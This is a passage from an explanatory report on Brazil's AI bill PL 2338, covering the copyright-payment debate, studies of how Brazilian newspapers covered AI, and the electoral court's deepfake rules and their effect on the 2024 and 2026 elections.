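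On the day of the letter, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) criticised the attempt to remove the chapter. The culture ministry's copyright office responded in a presentation to the Chamber the following September. It argued that deleting the chapter would hurt developers, because training without permission already breaks at least six provisions of existing law for each work used, and a clear rule would spare them lawsuits with unpredictable results. The argument is good if the ministry is right about existing law. OpenAI disputed that reading in the Folha case, but Wolters Kluwer's analysis supports the ministry, finding commercial training without permission very difficult to justify under Brazilian law.

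The office replied that foreign companies training models abroad must respect Brazilian law if they want to sell their products in Brazil. Branco disagreed, arguing that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, an author whose work is used in another country has to rely on that country's law. A company could therefore train for free where the law permits it and then sell the finished model in Brazil, leaving Brazil without the payments or the development. He added that large companies could afford licences more easily than start-ups, so a rule meant to charge large companies might end up protecting them.

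The government seems to have accepted part of this criticism. Souza told the August hearing that the government had proposed changes to the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro. One change would require payment for any system on the Brazilian market, wherever it was trained. This would close the gap that Branco described if Brazilian courts could enforce it, but start-ups would still need to pay for licences.

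### The chapter in the Chamber

The government's other proposals would change who gets the money. Individual creators could not waive or transfer their right to payment, and they and small companies would have to negotiate collectively. Commercial use of a system's output would also need a licence. Another proposal would stop a company from punishing copyright owners who refuse to let it use their work. News publishers fear they would lose their place in Google's search results if they refused to let its AI use their content.

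Other groups wanted the copyright rules made stricter or looser. The book publishers' union asked the Chamber to delete the exemption for research institutions and libraries. In July 2026 Gandelman warned the IAB that the Chamber was discussing removing all or part of the copyright chapter. The Rio Times reported that industry groups had pointed to the government's tax breaks for data centres and argued that there was little point in building the centres if training AI in Brazil became too expensive. At the August hearing, the council's president said members were still waiting for Ribeiro's report.

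### Did the interest affect the coverage?

Newspapers' financial interest in the copyright chapter is well documented, but the evidence that it biased their reporting is much weaker. The articles that aren't paywalled give mixed evidence of bias.

In its report on the artists' visit, Congresso em Foco quoted Lavigne at length but no opponent of the payment rule. It mentioned lobbying by technology companies only in connection with social network algorithms. The site also published the articles by Monte and Egydio, though it invited readers with other views to submit their own. The opening of Brasil de Fato's (2024) report on the same vote did not mention copyright. The Rio Times put the critics in its headline and then gave the creators' reply, although it too is a publisher. Neither The Rio Times nor Congresso em Foco told readers that it could also benefit from the rule.

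Folha de S.Paulo's articles on OpenAI help show whether the paper disclosed its own interests, although the two described here are not about the bill and appeared after the deal. *Editora L&PM vai à Justiça contra OpenAI por suposta violação de direitos* (2026) covered a book publisher's demand that OpenAI explain whether it had trained on a pirated dictionary. The article mentioned Folha's own lawsuit and partnership, and Folha noted below the headline that OpenAI had not answered its questions.

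Three weeks earlier, Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) had not mentioned either, although the New York Times' case closely resembles Folha's. This is a failure of disclosure, but the article did not favour publishers. It reported the Wikimedia Foundation's argument that training on protected works should be legal in the United States, and that only reproducing them in a chatbot's answers should require permission.

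Folha's investigation into pirated books is a harder case because the paper had a stake in the subject but still published accurate and important reporting. In August 2025, the month it sued OpenAI, Folha reported that Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft had used at least 109 Brazilian books from a pirated collection. L&PM, the publisher in the November article, said it had confirmed that its dictionary was in the collection, as Folha had reported.

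A fairer test of bias would be to compare how each daily covered two letters that appeared within a week of each other, one from the singer Monte and one from the industry associations. If a paper gave Monte's letter a full report and ignored the associations' letter, its readers would have missed the main argument against a rule that could pay the paper.

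## How thorough was the coverage, and what did it say about AI in elections?

Content analyses, in which researchers classify a defined set of articles and count the results, give a broader view of how well the press covered AI than individual articles can. Three such studies cover Brazilian news about AI, but none follows PL 2338 from its introduction to the Senate vote.

### Three studies of AI coverage

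*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) analyzes the 3,560 online articles in which AI was a central subject, out of 7,514 that mentioned it. Software sorted these into topics by the words they shared, and the researchers read the ten most typical articles in each topic to interpret it. *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Essenfelder and Ranieri, 2026) classifies 104 printed articles one by one. *Inteligência artificial em destaque* (Fernandez, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, reprints a conference paper by Fernandez and three co-authors, who also used topic-sorting software.

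| Study | Articles | Outlets | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandes and Corsi | 3,560 | 13, including Folha, O Globo, G1 and UOL | July 2023 to February 2024 |
| Essenfelder and Ranieri | 104 | Print editions of Folha and O Globo | January 2024 |
| Fernandez | 2,557 | G1, Metrópoles, Folha and CNN Brasil | 2016 to 2024 |

Estadão is missing from all three.

Hernandes and Corsi concluded that workplace uses and product launches dominated the coverage. AI at work was the largest topic, with 1,089 articles, followed by new products and how-to guides, with 632. A topic combining elections and regulation had 290 articles, or 8% of the total. It was the most prominent local issue, though the two technology sites in the sample barely covered it.

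They also wrote that concerns about society got limited space. Most of that space went to elections and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people made with AI. A topic on ethical dilemmas and misuse, largely about faked images, had 524 articles, and 27 more covered school students who made pornographic deepfakes of classmates. Together with the elections topic, these account for 841 of the 927 articles in the "society" category. Racism and surveillance received far less attention. Racism came up only 52 times, mostly in reports on election rules that listed racist content among the things platforms must remove.

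Workplace stories may not have dominated the coverage, despite the first set of numbers. When Hernandes and Corsi sorted the same articles with a second program, BERTopic, the work topic shrank from 1,089 articles to 266. Society became the largest category, with 944 articles, compared with 647 for products and 556 for the economy. BERTopic left about 1,000 articles unsorted, and many of those may be about work, so the first result could still be right. But the ranking changed with the software, so it is weak evidence of what newspapers thought important.

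Essenfelder and Ranieri judged the coverage in Folha and O Globo superficial, with little diversity of opinion. Their best evidence is the sourcing. Most articles cited only one or two sources, and seven cited none. The most common sources were second-hand quotations taken from other news outlets. Companies and market analysts came next, while academics, politicians and civil society groups appeared less often.

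The criticism of the sourcing is fair, but the number of sources is a crude measure of depth because a short news item needs fewer than a long investigation. The sample also covers only one month, and some of the study's figures conflict. News and feature articles make up 62.5% of the sample in the results section and 80% in the discussion section.

The findings on tone are more informative. Articles about the economy were mostly positive about AI and associated it with efficiency and opportunity. Among articles about politics, 13 were negative and none was positive. In Folha, 60% of opinion pieces were negative about AI and none was positive, while in O Globo 82% were neutral.

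Fernandez and colleagues sorted each portal's articles separately, then selected the topics that differed most between portals. These were AI in Brazilian politics and the European Union's AI rules for G1, digital manipulation and chatbots for Metrópoles, jobs and health for Folha, and technology companies and devices for CNN Brasil. Regulation and disinformation are therefore among the study's main themes. Their absence from Folha's list does not show that Folha ignored them, because selecting for differences could leave out subjects that all four portals covered.

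### What the studies show about the bill

All three studies found coverage of regulation, but each uses the term for much more than PL 2338. Hernandes and Corsi found articles about AI bills in Congress within their elections topic, again with a focus on deepfakes. Essenfelder and Ranieri list regulation, products and technology as the three most frequent sub-themes. They link regulation's prominence to the debate over social networks' liability for defamation and fake news, which is closer to the Fake News Bill than to the AI bill. Fernandez mentions PL 2338 once, as background to G1's political coverage. None of the three studies gives the number of articles about the bill.

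Only Essenfelder and Ranieri classified the sources that articles cited. Fernandez did not analyse sources, and Hernandes and Corsi counted names instead. Of the 20 most frequent names, 15 related to big technology companies, which Hernandes and Corsi took as a sign of corporate influence on the news. They may be right, but their count does not separate quotations from passing mentions, and an article criticising Google adds to Google's total. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections and makes rules for campaigns, was also in the top 20, with 494 mentions.

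The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fernandez and co-authors found that health was one of Folha's two topics, while Essenfelder and Ranieri found little about it in Folha or O Globo. A newspaper can publish many health stories over several years and few in one January. Regulation also looks more important in a sample of two general newspapers than in one that includes technology and business sites. The choice of software also affects the results, since Fernandez and co-authors used BERTopic, which also made society the largest category in the bigger sample.

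None of the samples includes the Senate's vote in December 2024. The two with exact dates both begin after Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023 and end by February 2024. Fernandez presented the conference paper on 21 November, before the vote. The criticism that newspapers covered AI superficially may apply to their coverage of PL 2338, but these studies did not test that.

### The electoral court's rules

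The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) approved its first detailed rules on AI in campaigns on 27 February 2024, while PL 2338 was still in a Senate committee. *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) amended the court's 2019 rules on campaign advertising and appeared in its official gazette on 4 March.

The resolution allows most uses of AI if the campaign discloses them. Anyone who uses AI to create or alter images or sound in campaign material must say so prominently and name the technology. The notice goes at the start of an audio recording, in a watermark on a still image, and on every page of printed material. Campaigns don't need a label for improving picture or sound quality, for logos, or for the customary montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. They may also use labelled chatbots, but a chatbot may not impersonate the candidate or another real person.

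The rules forbid deepfakes, even labelled ones. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, to help or harm a candidate. It applies even if the person consents, so candidates may not make deepfakes of themselves. A separate provision forbids any fabricated or manipulated content that spreads clearly false claims and could upset the balance of the election. A candidate who breaks either rule can be barred from running or, if already elected, removed from office. Platforms share liability if they don't immediately remove certain content during the election period, including AI material that breaks the labelling rules.

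The press gave the decision a lot of attention. In Hernandes and Corsi's sample, 27 and 28 February were two of the four days with unusually many articles about AI, mainly because of the TSE's rules. Folha and G1 both put the deepfake ban in their headlines on the 27th. Congresso em Foco also led with the ban and correctly reported that campaigns would have to identify chatbots and avatars. Brasil de Fato later explained the labels accurately but misdated the court's approval to March and cited the 2019 resolution, which the new one had amended. Hernandes and Corsi also make a mistake when they say the court banned chatbots that communicate directly with voters, since it banned only those that impersonate someone.

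### Reporting on the 2024 campaign

The official campaign for mayors and city councils began on 16 August 2024, with voting on 6 October and run-offs on 27 October. Hernandes and Corsi's sample ends on 29 February, two days after the court approved its rules, so it shows that newspapers were interested in electoral deepfakes before the campaign but does not cover what they published during it. The best evidence on the campaign comes from two projects that tracked AI content and recorded some of the press's findings.

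*AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (AI Observatory in Elections, 2024) collected cases from platforms, news outlets and fact-checkers. The observatory, a project of the research group Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil, concluded that the expected mass use of AI had not happened. It found isolated cases, most with little impact, and most of the fake news in circulation did not involve AI. The fact-checking site Aos Fatos had found that candidates who advertised on Meta's platforms used AI mainly to make campaign jingles, which helped candidates for city councils in particular.

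The other project, DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024), identified 78 confirmed or alleged political deepfakes between 1 May and 27 October. DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council. The deepfakes came from 67 of Brazil's 5,568 municipalities. Forty-eight were videos and 17 were audio recordings. Twenty-seven accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct, and five were pornography that targeted women running for office.

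This count could be too high or too low. DFRLab searched for posts and news reports that mentioned deepfakes or AI, and monitored 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 profiles of candidates and would-be candidates. It would probably have missed convincing fakes that nobody questioned, and could have counted false accusations. In the southern city of Gravataí, for instance, a judge ordered a council candidate to remove a supposed deepfake showing two rivals as clowns, but a second judge recognised it as a crude montage. DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ (2024) had earlier described how hard it was to collect data on synthetic content and recognise it. Because DFRLab relied partly on news reports, its count also cannot show how many cases the press missed.

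The hardest case for fact-checkers came from the run-off in Fortaleza. In a recording that circulated on WhatsApp, a voice that sounded like the Liberal Party's candidate, André Fernandes, talked about giving money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes (not the digital rights campaigner of the same name) called it a deepfake and reported it to the police. One expert consulted by the fact-checking project Comprova found irregularities in rhythm and intonation that suggested the recording could be artificial, edited or an imitation, but another identified the voice as the candidate's. Detection software also gave conflicting results.

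Comprova published the disagreement without choosing a side. That was probably the best it could do, because a wrong verdict either way could have misled voters just before the election. DFRLab noted that Fernandes had given no evidence of forgery. It discussed the case as an example of the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, although no one had established that this recording was genuine.

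Journalists were also targets. DFRLab found ten cases in which someone manipulated news footage or impersonated a presenter. Two candidates, in Maranhão and Paraíba, posted videos in which a fake William Bonner, the anchor of the country's most-watched news programme, promoted them. In one, the fake Bonner called a woman the best candidate for the city council. Such fakes exploit viewers' trust in the news, which gives news organisations a reason to expose them.

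Folha reported on a different problem, mistakes by AI companies' own chatbots. Days before the run-off in São Paulo, it found that Meta's new assistant gave wrong information about the candidates. According to AI Observatory in Elections, the assistant put the mayor, Ricardo Nunes, in the wrong party and falsely described him as a former federal deputy who had been the Bolsonaro government's leader in Congress. Meta replied that the technology was new and might not always give the expected results. In September, Jornal da Paraíba had shown that Google's Gemini still provided information about candidates in João Pessoa, despite Google's promise to restrict political answers.

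These two reports are valuable because the debate before the election had been mostly about deepfakes. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may get a false answer even though nobody meant to deceive her. The court's AI rules dealt mainly with campaign material and the platforms that carried it, so they were poorly suited to this problem.

### Did reports connect the rules with the bill?

Some reports explained that the court had acted because Congress had not. Brasil de Fato wrote that the TSE had approved its rules when there were no laws on AI. Itabira Online, a local news site, also said this and quoted a lawyer for a broadcasters' association, who thought the court was using its existing powers effectively. Scholars gave a similar explanation. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) describes the resolution as a response to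 the lack of a federal law, and Hernandes and Corsi add that elections come every two years and cannot wait for Congress.

Another article in Brasil de Fato mentioned PL 2338 by name. It noted that both the AI bill and the Fake News Bill were stuck in Congress, and predicted that legislators' failure to act would seriously harm the country in the 2024 elections. Correio Braziliense had been more hopeful that January, when it presented the elections as the first test of the bill's limits on AI.

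Both articles probably overestimated what PL 2338 could have done by October. Even if the Senate had met its April target, the Chamber would still have had to vote. The bill's duties fall mainly on those who develop and use AI systems, while the court could regulate campaign advertising directly and punish candidates. The Senate's final text does require an identifier in synthetic content, which might have made some fakes easier to trace. The serious consequences that Brasil de Fato predicted are also hard to reconcile with the limited impact that AI Observatory in Elections found.

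The content analyses give only indirect evidence of how often reports connected the electoral court's rules with the bill. The first program that Hernandes and Corsi used put the court's rules and the bills in Congress in one topic. In Fernandez, the typical words of G1's political topic include "TSE" (the court's acronym), "elections", "Senate" and "proposal". Reports on the two subjects evidently used similar language, but software can group articles by vocabulary even if none of them explains how the rules and the bill are related.

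The same situation arose in 2026. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reported that the fact-checking agency Lupa had found a 308% rise in the spread of AI-made fake content between those years. On 2 March 2026, O Popular (2026) reported, the TSE issued Resolution 23.755, which forbids campaigns from publishing new AI content showing candidates or public figures in the days around the vote. The federal prosecutors' office (MPF) considers the main addition on AI to be the prohibitions on companies that offer AI systems. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote on PL 2338 until after the elections, leaving companies without a general AI law but immediately bound by the TSE's strict rules.
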